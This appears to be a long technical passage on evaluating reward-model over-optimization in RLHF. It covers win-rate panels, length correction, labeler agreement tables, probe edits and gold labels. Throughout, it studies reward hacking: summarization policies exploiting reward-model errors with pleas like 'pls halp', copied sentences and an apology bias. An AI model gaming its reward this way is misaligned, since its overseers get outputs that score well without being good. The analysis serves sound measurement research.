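The prompts should not have been used for training or for choosing between models. Stiennon and colleagues set aside 1,913 posts for choosing models and left them out of the final evaluations. Judges then compare every policy's output with the same reference output for that prompt, so that win rates at different optimization strengths are comparable. The reference can be a human-written answer or an output that the researcher samples once from the starting model and reuses in every comparison.

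Poor reference summaries can make a policy look better than it is. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers rated the first three sentences of news articles above the reference summaries (6.23 to 5.54 on a 7-point scale). This looked like human misjudgment, so the researchers reread a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler had preferred the opening sentences by 3 points or more. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article, probably because the news sites had written them as highlights to go with a headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably and that the reference summaries were poor.

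The judges should not know the source of each output. The researcher randomizes the order within each pair and includes outputs from every optimization strength in each session. Blinding breaks down on heavily optimized outputs because they repeat phrases such as "pls halp", which judges learn to recognize after a few examples. Limiting how many outputs each judge sees from any one policy helps a little.

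Small panels can detect large failures but not the point where quality begins to fall. Suppose people prefer one policy's outputs to the reference 65% of the time and the next policy's 60%. With 400 separate pairs for each policy, the standard error of that 5-point difference is 3.4 points. With 1,600 pairs each, it is 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect the drop, but six policies would then need 9,600 judgments. Using the same prompts for every policy usually reduces the number needed.

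Judges' standards can also change as they gain practice or as new people join. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues put comparisons between the starting model's summaries and human-written ones into most batches. Neither source changes over time, so a shift in how often people preferred one to the other would have meant that the judges had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant. Showing the same pairs to different judges in each batch also removes the variation between posts, without the risk that judges remember their earlier answers. The check needs a fair number of pairs, because with 100 separate pairs per batch, the rate could differ between two batches by nearly 14 percentage points by chance.

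### Controlling for length

Optimized outputs are often longer, and people may prefer them for that reason. Stiennon and colleagues estimated what would happen at equal length with a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{policy}} + b\,\log\frac{\text{length of the policy's output}}{\text{length of the reference}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a person prefers the policy's output, $a$ is a separate constant for each policy, and $b$ is the effect of length. Setting the length term to zero gives the preference at equal length. For Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter policy, this was 65%, compared with 70% before the correction. To illustrate with invented numbers, outputs 25% longer than the reference and a $b$ of 1 would produce a drop of that size. The method needs policies whose output lengths overlap, which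 is partly why they had restricted the human-written summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens.

The 5 points are not evidence of reward-model error, because the reward model had learned a preference that people really had. OpenAI explains that the labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies converged on the maximum length. Whether the preference for length is a misjudgment depends on how much a reader values coverage over brevity.

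To test whether the reward model exaggerates the preference, the researcher can regress its score gaps on the same length ratios and compare the two values of $b$. Some evidence suggests that the 2020 reward model did. When labelers improved a summary by making it longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model and a separate group of people both picked the improved version about 89% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, people picked it about 76% of the time and the reward model only 63% to 66% (Stiennon and colleagues).

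### What the 2020 panel found

Stiennon and colleagues used most of this procedure in their 2020 over-optimization experiment. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on about 47,000 comparisons. The most heavily optimized summaries in that training data came from best-of-63 sampling, at a KL divergence of 3.2, and from a PPO policy, at 1.8. They then weakened the KL penalty to train PPO policies with divergences of up to 250.

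The labelers' win rate first rose with the prediction and then fell below it, so the reward-model gap $G_{\text{RM}}$ started small and grew until it exceeded any plausible human gap.

The win rate might also have fallen because the judges became stricter, but their answers on the anchor comparisons hardly changed. Or the judges might have been rejecting good summaries. Reading the summaries rules this out at a divergence of 250, but nobody published gold labels that could rule it out at moderate optimization strengths, where the win rate had only begun to fall.

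The optimization strength at which quality starts to fall depends on the reward model. In 2022 OpenAI put it at a KL divergence of around 10 for reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization. But Stiennon and colleagues' final policies from 2020 had divergences of 14 and 18, and people still preferred their summaries to the human-written ones. Those policies used newer reward models, whose training data included about 12,000 comparisons with at least one summary from a PPO policy trained against the older reward model. These comparisons covered outputs that the older reward model hadn't been trained on, which may be why the newer models remained reliable under stronger optimization. Stiennon and colleagues had also cleaned the data and improved the training settings by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new labels alone.

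A researcher who adds a panel's judgments to the training data needs new judgments to test the next reward model, because that model will have learned the panel's answers.

### Comparing the reward model with ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues ran a second experiment that helps rule out one kind of human misjudgment. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter starting model and kept the one scored highest by one of three reward models or by ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. This method, called best-of-n, depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare measures that use different scales.

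People's preference for summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than for those selected by any of the reward models. Further selection also seemed to harm quality much faster with ROUGE.

The summaries that ROUGE selected did not keep gaining approval as selection grew stronger, so the judges were responding to something more specific than strong selection. But the reward models had learned from labelers like the judges, and ROUGE had not. If those labelers shared a bad habit, such as overlooking a certain kind of false statement, a reward model could have learned to exploit it, which would partly explain why it beat ROUGE.

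### Using a second reward model instead of people

Panels of human judges are expensive, and much later research does without them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* takes its "gold" scores from a reward model, and explains that researchers had often seen overoptimization but not measured it carefully because human data is expensive. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also tracks gold scores against KL divergence over repeated rounds of training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a gold reward model to choose between the policy's outputs and reference responses, and checks every 50 training steps how often the training reward model agrees with it. These experiments show how one learned score diverges from another. It remains uncertain whether people's judgments of current models would follow the same curve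 as in 2020.

A developer can run a similar check with existing preference data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in two and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against the first reward model and tracked its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. This method exposes errors that the two reward models don't share. If both make the same mistake, because their labels came from similar people looking at similar outputs, the two scores rise together and the mistake goes undetected.

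The point where the two scores separate is a good place to concentrate human judgments, so the split still helps in choosing which policies to show a panel. It does not replace the panel's judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls for held-out human judgments of the final system, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

### What a panel can miss

Judges from the labelers' own pool are the right people for measuring how far the reward model departs from the labelers' judgment, but they share the labelers' blind spots, so their approval does not rule out human misjudgment. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the copied summaries their models produced in 2019 exploited labelers' simple heuristics, and those summaries would have passed such a panel. OpenAI acknowledges that human preferences can fail to measure what matters, but sets that issue aside to study reward-model error.

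Recruiting different judges isn't enough to distinguish reward-model error from human misjudgment. If doctors reject medical answers that the reward model scored highly, the reward model may have mispredicted the original labelers, or it may have predicted them correctly while the labelers knew less medicine than the doctors. To separate the two explanations, the researcher has to show the same pairs of answers to both groups.

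Reading outputs quickly has the opposite weakness, because an output can look fine even when its high score comes from reward-model error. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not looking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher in about 66% of pairs, and the larger model did so in about 25%. Most of the training posts concerned relationships, where such a question often belongs, and the reward model may have learned to reward it everywhere. The closing pleas in the over-optimized summaries could be a more extreme form of the same error. A quick reader would notice "pls halp" but could easily miss "What should I do?"

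OpenAI also shows an ordinary summary of the gymnastics post. The summary ends, "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?" The man was worried about being 28 and mentioned San Jose only in passing. The sentence gets his reason wrong but reads smoothly, so a hurried judge might miss the error.

Extreme optimization may also reveal a different fault from the one that appears at normal strength. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a theoretical reason, comparing light-tailed reward errors, where very large errors are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed ones, where they are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty can keep raising true quality, but if they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model, even with the penalty in place. Extreme optimization may therefore exploit a few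 huge errors that a milder policy would seldom reach.

The nonsense at a divergence of 250 is therefore weak evidence about a policy at 14. The policy at 14 might earn its reward from a preference for length that its labelers really had, even though optimizing much harder against the same reward model produces misspelled pleas for help that no labeler ever liked. To explain a behavior in a released model, a developer needs the panel to judge outputs that show the behavior and were produced at the optimization strength used for release.

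## Comparing reward-model and human agreement on unfamiliar outputs

A win rate is an average, so the reward model and the panel can agree on it even when they prefer different outputs in individual pairs. Comparing their choices pair by pair is a stricter test. If the reward model usually picks the same output as labelers on familiar pairs, but often picks the other one when the outputs come from the optimized policy, reward-model error is the likely explanation. However, labelers also disagree with one another, and they may disagree more on the new outputs because those are harder to tell apart.

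The test therefore needs four agreement rates. On familiar pairs, which resemble the reward model's training data but weren't part of it, the researcher measures how often the reward model picks the same output as a labeler, and how often two labelers judging independently agree with each other. The researcher then measures both rates again on pairs from the optimized policy. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

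If the reward model's agreement with labelers falls but labelers' agreement with each other does not, the reward model has become worse at predicting them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this loss a "reward-model generalization gap". If both rates fall, the researcher has to work out how much of the reward model's fall comes from the labelers' inconsistency. If neither falls, the reward model predicts labelers as well as before, but the labelers may still be wrong, since two people can agree because the same trick fooled both. Casper and colleagues warn that failures in training and evaluation will be correlated when human approval is the signal for both.

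### The 2020 agreement tables

Stiennon and colleagues published these rates for several sets of Reddit summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same sampling settings, so neither could be preferred just because a better model wrote it. In the table, B stands for billion parameters, a supervised model is trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

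| Source of both summaries | Two labelers agree | 6.7B reward model agrees with labeler | 1.3B reward model agrees with labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 65.8% ± 2.0 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% ± 1.1 |
| 6.7B policy after PPO | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |

From the first row to the last, the 6.7B reward model's agreement with labelers fell by 8.5 points, and the labelers' agreement with each other fell by 8.2 points. The reward model's drop is therefore not clear evidence that it failed on outputs its training data didn't cover.

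The optimized policy's summaries were probably just harder to choose between. The researchers struggled with such pairs too. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time on two samples from a single optimized policy, compared with about 80% on the easiest comparisons. When they discussed the pairs, they agreed about 95% of the time.

The 6.7B supervised model is the better baseline, since PPO training started from it. From that baseline, the reward model's agreement fell by 7.4 points and the labelers' by 10.4.

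The optimized outputs weren't completely unfamiliar to the reward model, because its training data included roughly 12,000 comparisons involving summaries from earlier PPO policies. The result therefore applies more to a reward model that its developers keep updating than to one trained only on the starting model's outputs.

### Removing the labelers' noise

A simple model of labeling shows how much of the fall the labelers' inconsistency can explain. Suppose each pair has a consensus choice, meaning the output that most labelers would pick, and each labeler matches it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labelers agree if both match the consensus or both miss it, so their rate of agreement $A$ is:

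$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

On the 1.3B supervised model's summaries, 68.6% agreement gives a $p$ of about 80%. On the optimized policy's summaries, 60.4% gives about 73%.

If the reward model matches the consensus with probability $q$, the same reasoning gives its rate of agreement $B$ with a single labeler:

$$B = qp + (1-q)(1-p) \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2B-1}{2(2p-1)}$$

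For the 6.7B reward model, $q$ is about 84% on the 1.3B supervised model's summaries and 77% on the optimized policy's. If $q$ had stayed at 84%, the labelers' extra noise would have lowered the raw agreement from 70.8% to 65.5%, which accounts for 5.3 points of the 8.5-point drop. With the 6.7B supervised model as the baseline, $q$ falls only from about 81% to 77%.

Chance could easily explain even this smaller fall. The labelers' agreement of 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points, about what 70 independent pairs would produce, and the formula magnifies that error. As a result, the 77% has a standard error of roughly 9 points, and the 84% has one of roughly 3. If the labelers' true agreement were two standard errors below 60.4%, it would be under 50% and the formula would have no solution. The 2020 tables are therefore too imprecise to show whether the reward model got worse. About 2,000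 pairs from the optimized policy, each judged by two labelers, would reduce the standard error of $q$ to around 3 points.

The correction can still detect a measure that has really failed. ROUGE, which measures shared wording, agreed with labelers on 57.7% of the 1.3B supervised model's pairs but only 49.9% of the optimized policy's, which is no better than chance. Noise alone would have left agreement near 56%. The observed figure is about two standard errors lower, which is reasonable evidence that ROUGE's already weak relationship to quality disappeared on the optimized policy's outputs.

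PPO did not train this policy against the 1.3B reward model, but that model's $q$ still fell from about 76% to 66%, a larger drop than for the 6.7B reward model used in training. If the policy had mainly been exploiting errors peculiar to the 6.7B model, we would expect the 6.7B model's $q$ to fall more. But both reward models learned from the same labels and may share errors, so this is only weak evidence against exploitation.

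### Checking the independence assumption

The formula assumes that labelers are equally reliable on every pair, though some pairs are surely easier than others. If half the pairs were obvious and labelers matched the consensus only 60% of the time on the rest, the formula would give a perfect reward model a $q$ of 92%.

Pairs with more than two labels can test the simple model, in which labelers match the consensus equally often on every pair. If that rate is 80%, a labeler should agree with the majority of three others about 74.4% of the time. If instead some pairs were obvious to everyone and labelers chose at random on the rest, a labeler would agree with the majority no more often than with one other labeler, which is 68.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 74.4%, with a standard error of 2 points, using groups of at least three labelers. The simple model therefore fits the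 1.3B supervised model's summaries well, unless the pairs that got several labels were unusual. On the optimized policy's summaries, it predicts 64.5% and they measured 66.0%, but the standard error of 7.6 points makes that a very weak check.

Such checks cannot detect errors that labelers share, because the formula counts a labeler who makes the same mistake as the others as accurate. This is acceptable for measuring reward-model error, which is defined by what labelers would say, but a high $q$ is not evidence that the labelers are right.

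### Why labeler agreement is not a ceiling

On the 1.3B supervised model's summaries, the 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers slightly more often (70.8%) than they agreed with each other (68.6%). It is tempting to conclude that the reward model had learned everything the labels could teach it. But a comparison between two labelers contains two noisy choices, while a comparison between a reward model and a labeler contains only one. A reward model that always picked the consensus output would agree with a single labeler at rate $p$, which exceeds the labelers' agreement with each other by:

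$$p - \big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is between 50% and 100%, and it is 12 points when $p$ is 80%. The real ceiling was therefore about 80% for the 1.3B supervised model's summaries and 73% for the optimized policy's, and the reward model was about 10 points below both. A policy could still exploit errors in that gap, even though the reward model looks as good as a person.

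In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) noted that reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons usually peaked at 60–75%, and called for research into the true upper bounds for different kinds of preference data. Without that bound, 70% accuracy could reflect either an excellent reward model tested against noisy labels or a mediocre one tested against careful labels. Collecting a second label on a few hundred held-out pairs is a cheap way to estimate the bound.

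### Errors that all the optimized outputs share

Comparing outputs from a single policy can miss a reward-model error that raises all their scores equally. Suppose every optimized summary ends with a plea for help, and the reward model adds 2 points for it. Both summaries in a pair get the 2 points, so the difference between their scores stays the same, and the reward model may agree with labelers as often as before.

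The researcher therefore also needs mixed pairs, with one output from the optimized policy and one from the starting model. The 2 points do not cancel in these pairs, so the reward model will choose the optimized output too often. But if one policy is plainly better, a reward model can agree with labelers on most mixed pairs just by recognizing which policy wrote each output. Stiennon and colleagues avoided that problem by using pairs from one source. Because each kind of pair has a weakness, a thorough test reports agreement on the two kinds separately.

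### Probes with a known better version

Agreement rates depend on which pairs of outputs are sampled. A researcher who suspects a particular error can instead construct pairs in which one version is better by design, and measure how often the reward model scores it higher.

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to summaries, and each original and its edited version form a pair of this kind. The people who compared the two versions did not know which one had been edited.

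| Effect of the edit | People chose the edited version | 6.7B reward model chose it | 1.3B reward model chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shortening edits, 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the 6.7B reward model. The set of edits was small, and the figures have no standard errors. If the shortfall of 10 to 14 points is real, it probably understates the reward model's error. Labelers have lapses of attention and a reward model doesn't, so a reward model that had learned the consensus would choose the improved version at least as often as individual people do.

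This error hardly shows up in the ordinary pairs. On the 6.7B supervised model's summaries, the reward model picked the longer one 60.3% of the time and labelers 56.9%. Correcting the labelers' figure for noise raises it to about 61%, so the reward model seems to favor length no more than the labelers' consensus does. Longer summaries often cover more of the post, so preferring them is right in many ordinary pairs. The error shows up in the edits because they include many cases in which the shorter version is better.

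Single-word edits also show how sensitive the reward model is to wording. Changing "loved" to "liked" in a summary about a girl who chose someone else raised the score by 0.82. In another summary, about a friend who smashed the writer's phone, correcting "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone" lowered the score by 0.64. The reward model therefore predicted that labelers would choose the uncorrected version about 65% of the time.

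Other tests need no human editor. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that whoever did something now had it done to them. The 6.7B reward model preferred the original summary 97.4% of the time and the 1.3B model 93.1%, so both responded to more than vocabulary. They also shuffled the first three sentences of a post. The 6.7B model preferred the original order 75.5% of the time and the 1.3B model 68.1%.

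The larger reward model scored the doubled title higher in 42% of pairs, compared with about 15% for the 1.3B model. Because the larger model agreed with labelers more often, choosing between the two by that measure would have favored the one more likely to reward repetition.

A failed probe shows that the reward model has an error, but the policy may not be exploiting it. The researcher should also count how often the feature, here a repeated title, appears in outputs from the optimized policy and from the starting model. If the optimized policy doesn't repeat titles, that error isn't the source of its reward.

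### Errors too rare to lower the average

Probes only cover errors that somebody thought to look for, but optimization can find others. Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to one output in 1,000 and otherwise predicts labelers perfectly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an output, too few to notice when measured accuracy has a standard error of 1 or 2 percentage points. Best-of-n sampling will pick such an output whenever there is one among the n samples, which happens 40% of the time at n = 512 and 87% of the time at n = 2,048. Reinforcement learning can do more damage because it makes the overrated outputs more common.

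*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a narrow error of this sort. A reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed. Whether that counts as reward-model error in the sense used here depends on whether labelers would have liked the apologies too. A few dozen comparisons between responses with and without apologies could settle this.

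*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that average accuracy can also hide a failure confined to one kind of prompt or to a minority of raters. It recommends monitoring both held-out accuracy and examples with extreme reward during training. An agreement test can apply this by drawing some pairs from the highest-scoring outputs and reporting their results separately, since a random sample will contain very few of these outputs.

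### Accuracy away from the training data

A reward model's accuracy is relative to a set of outputs, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines it that way. The paper notes that, during training, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs on the training prompts. Accuracy measured on a benchmark's prompts and outputs may therefore be misleading.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect agreement to decline. If a reward model can't represent the labelers' preferences exactly, training fits it best to outputs like the labeled ones. Once the policy produces different outputs, a different fit would usually be better, and even unlimited labels on the starting model's outputs would not produce it. The paper demonstrates this on a toy task in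 which the policy picks a point on a plane and a very small neural network has to learn a bumpy reward. The network's accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell quickly, and the true reward improved at first and then worsened.

The language-model experiments are harder to interpret. Other AI models, usually a reward model, supplied the labels, so human misjudgment played no part. The method retrained the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those whose summaries the current policy was more likely to write. It also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from a recent policy instead of the original one. Together, these changes raised a 1-billion-parameter summarizer's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. In a separate set of single runs, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with the new penalty and the old reward model, and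 71.7% with the full method. About two-thirds of this second gain came without any change to the reward model, so the gain is a poor measure of how inaccurate the reward model had become.

### What benchmark scores predict

Public benchmarks are the easiest evidence to get about a reward model, and their scores predict the results of mild optimization. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased queries from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They ran 113 reward models on the test and also used each one to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as math, coding and factual questions. The benchmark scores correlated with the task results at 0.87. Scores on *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark focused on subtle errors and differences of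 style, also tracked the gains from best-of-n selection on code and math.

Best-of-16 optimizes only weakly against the reward model, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models, benchmark scores were much less informative. They roughly identified the poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers produced policies that barely improved or did worse. These reward models came from a different model lineage than the policy, or were trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that a high benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker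 to fool with gibberish also ranked first on this benchmark.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in a simulation. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as imperfect copies. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and copies of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model noisier but doesn't create a narrow bias like the apology bias, so accuracy may predict policy performance even less well when the errors are systematic.

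They also tested which pairs make accuracy more informative. The quality of the responses mattered more than whether they came from the model that training would start from, which did not consistently help. For PPO, the most predictive pairs had one response ranked near the top and one near the middle, probably because a strongly optimized policy mostly produces highly ranked outputs. Collecting more responses per prompt also helped, even with the same total annotation budget. An agreement test for a PPO policy should therefore include many pairs in which both outputs are fairly good. Labelers are also noisiest on these pairs, and second labels are most useful there.

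Benchmarks like RewardBench 2 are also limited in how well they can separate reward-model error from human misjudgment, because Malik and colleagues deliberately scored reward models on correctness rather than on people's preferences. A reward model that rates a confident falsehood above the truth loses points even if it correctly predicted what its labelers would prefer. A low score on the factual questions therefore can't be attributed to reward-model error until labelers have judged the same responses.

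## Checking human judges against experts and known answers

To measure the human gap, a researcher needs gold labels for the same pairs of outputs that the labelers judged. These labels have to come from a source without the labelers' errors, although every such source has some errors of its own.

### Choosing a source of gold labels

| Source | Main cost | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers, such as solved math problems | Collecting questions that the policy hasn't seen | The answer key has errors, or a correct answer follows from bad reasoning |
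| Thorough tests, such as running a program on many inputs | Writing tests that cover the whole task | A faulty program passes because no test covers the fault |
| Planted flaws | An editor's time | The planted flaws are easier to spot than the policy's own |
| Researchers' consensus | Many hours for few labels | Researchers share assumptions and may hope for a certain result |
| Domain experts with more time | High pay and slow work | Experts disagree, or apply standards that users don't share |

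Known answers and thorough tests are usually the best choice for tasks that have them. Many tasks don't, and for those the cheapest option is often to plant flaws. An editor takes outputs that someone has already verified, inserts one error into half of them, and mixes them with the labelers' ordinary work. Suppose labelers flag a share $d$ of the flawed outputs and a share $f$ of the clean ones. If a share $\pi$ of the policy's own outputs contains errors, labelers will flag this share of them:

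$$m = \pi d + (1-\pi) f \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \pi = \frac{m-f}{d-f}$$

If labelers catch 40% of planted errors, wrongly flag 5% of clean outputs and flag 12% of the policy's outputs, the policy's true error rate is about 20%. This estimate will be too low if the policy's own errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely if the policy has learned to get these labelers' approval.

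Planted items also have to look like the other items. In the 2019 summarization study by Ziegler and colleagues, the labeling company Scale AI planted comparisons with agreed answers so that it could remove freelancers who did badly on them. Those comparisons used the starting model's outputs, so as training changed the policy, a freelancer could have told them from the real work. The agreed answers also came from a small group of trusted labelers, so freelancers passed mostly by agreeing with that group, whether or not the researchers would have given the same answers.

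### The summaries that copied their source

The policies in that study are an early case that points to human misjudgment. After training on 60,000 labels, they copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarizing news articles. They copied selectively, starting about 28% of the Reddit summaries with the post's first three words but only 0.2% for posts that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay".

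Ziegler and colleagues tested each pairing below on 1,024 texts, with three labelers voting on each.

| Comparison | First option wins, Reddit | First option wins, news |
|---|---|---|
| Copying policy against human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Copying policy against the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| The source's first three sentences against human-written summary | 97% | 89% |

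Labelers who choose the copied text 96% of the time are applying some shared rule. Carelessness can't explain these results, because random errors pull win rates toward 50%.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. They checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each policy. The copying policy was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, while a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19. If so, the labelers followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete. This doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that labelers took the shortcut mentioned earlier and checked mainly for copying. Quality control was harder because labels had to arrive during training, and the team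 did not catch the habit.

Later work by Stiennon and colleagues supports different answers for news and Reddit posts. They reread news judgments, as described earlier, and found that the human-written summaries were often poor, so it was reasonable to prefer an article's opening sentences. On Reddit, the 2019 labelers had preferred a post's opening sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' more carefully trained labelers gave simple copying methods low ratings. This contrast suggests that the 2019 labelers were partly at fault on Reddit, although the two results aren't strictly comparable because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered their posts and summaries for quality.

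Agreement rates from 2019 point the same way. People chose the best of four outputs, so guessing would produce 25% agreement.

| Who is compared | Reddit summaries | Cheerful story continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5 | 62% ± 5 |
| Two labelers | 46% ± 2 | 38% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% ± 5 | 44% ± 5 |

The paper's main text gives 46% as the rate of agreement between researchers and labelers on the Reddit task, which is the figure quoted earlier. The numbers in this table come from an appendix, where 46% is the rate of agreement between two labelers. The main text's figure for the story task also matches the two-labeler row, so the main text probably reports the wrong row for both tasks.

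If labelers had the same favorites as researchers and merely picked them less reliably, the first two rows would predict the third. Let each researcher pick the shared favorite with probability $p$, each labeler with probability $q$, and let misses fall evenly on the other three options. Two researchers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2/3$, which gives a $p$ of 77% for Reddit. The same formula gives a $q$ of 65% for labelers. A researcher and a labeler should agree with probability

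$$pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{3} \approx 52\%$$

The measured 38% is more than two and a half standard errors below the prediction, so the labelers seem to have had a standard of their own on Reddit summaries. For the story task, the prediction is 47% and the measured rate is 44%, so those labelers may have just been noisy. The comparisons behind this table used only the starting model's outputs, so the difference in standards predated optimization and could have entered the reward through the labels. The rates don't show that the difference concerned copying.

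Nobody can calculate the human gap for this study because Ziegler and colleagues did not publish their own preferences on the pairs in the win-rate table. They had often judged outputs themselves to check progress, but felt uneasy about reporting those numbers. They warn that evaluating a model with the same labelers who trained it is "perilous". Such an evaluation can show that training has fitted the labelers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the researchers wanted.

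### Training labelers to agree with researchers

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers closely. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labelers, discussed disagreements with them, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, some of which immediately showed them the researchers' choice and the reason for it. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Afterwards, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team monitor agreement. The researchers also held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

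The agreement rates quoted earlier, 77% (± 2) between labelers and researchers and 73% (± 4) among researchers, are for summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and exclude cases where someone had no preference. The final evaluations matter more for the human gap because they included optimized summaries. In those evaluations, labelers agreed with researchers as often as with each other, 73% of the time. If the labelers had shared a standard that differed from the researchers', as in the 2019 Reddit data, they would probably have agreed with researchers less often than with each other.

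The training data alone took thousands of labeler hours and a good deal of the researchers' time. When labelers have been selected and coached to agree with the researchers, high agreement shows only that they apply the researchers' standard, so it can't reveal mistakes that the researchers make too.

### Confident wording that hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared crowdworkers with more careful judges on one kind of error at a time. They had five language models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained factual errors, among other faults. The researchers then annotated 300 responses themselves as an estimate of the truth.

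The last column uses the planted-flaw formula. If workers never flagged a correct response, $f$ would be 0 and they would have caught a share $m/\pi$ of the faulty ones. If they raised any false alarms, they would have caught fewer.

| Style of response | Workers flagged a factual error | Researchers found one | Most that workers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
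| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

With the default style, workers missed at least about four in five of the responses with factual errors. This result is solid because the 16-point gap is about three times its standard error. The effect of style is less certain because the researchers annotated only about 60 responses per style. The gap is 17 points wider for assertive responses than for cautious ones, about 2.2 standard errors, but only 6 points wider than for default ones, which could easily be chance. The researchers who supplied the gold labels also knew the hypothesis and could presumably tell assertive responses from cautious ones.

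Inattention alone doesn't explain the workers' mistakes. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues planted responses that belonged to a different request, and workers rated them below the genuine ones more than 97% of the time. A labeler can therefore pass a standard attention check and still miss most factual errors. Workers also marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong more often than other responses, though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their bad overall impression of these responses seems to have influenced their judgment of the facts.

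These errors could affect a reward model, because developers usually train on overall preferences. When a separate group rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did, and assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68. Part of that correlation may be deserved, since a good answer can reasonably sound confident. The study offers only preliminary evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality, but the models also differed in other ways. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and error rates for current models could be quite different.

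### Separating missing information from poor judgment

The crowdworkers could have looked up the facts, since they were instructed to use Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to check two responses for seven kinds of error. Haste is a plausible cause of the missed errors, but the study didn't vary the time allowed, so the same workers might have missed them even with more time.

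An experiment can separate the causes by giving labelers from the same pool more material, more time, or both. Suppose that in the earlier worked example, where labelers chose the optimized output in 70% of pairs and gold labels favored it in 55%, the researcher tests four conditions with 400 pairs each:

| Condition | Labeler win rate |
|---|---|
| Original material and time | 70% |
| Original material, more time | 68% |
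| Full material, original time | 60% |
| Full material and more time | 57% |

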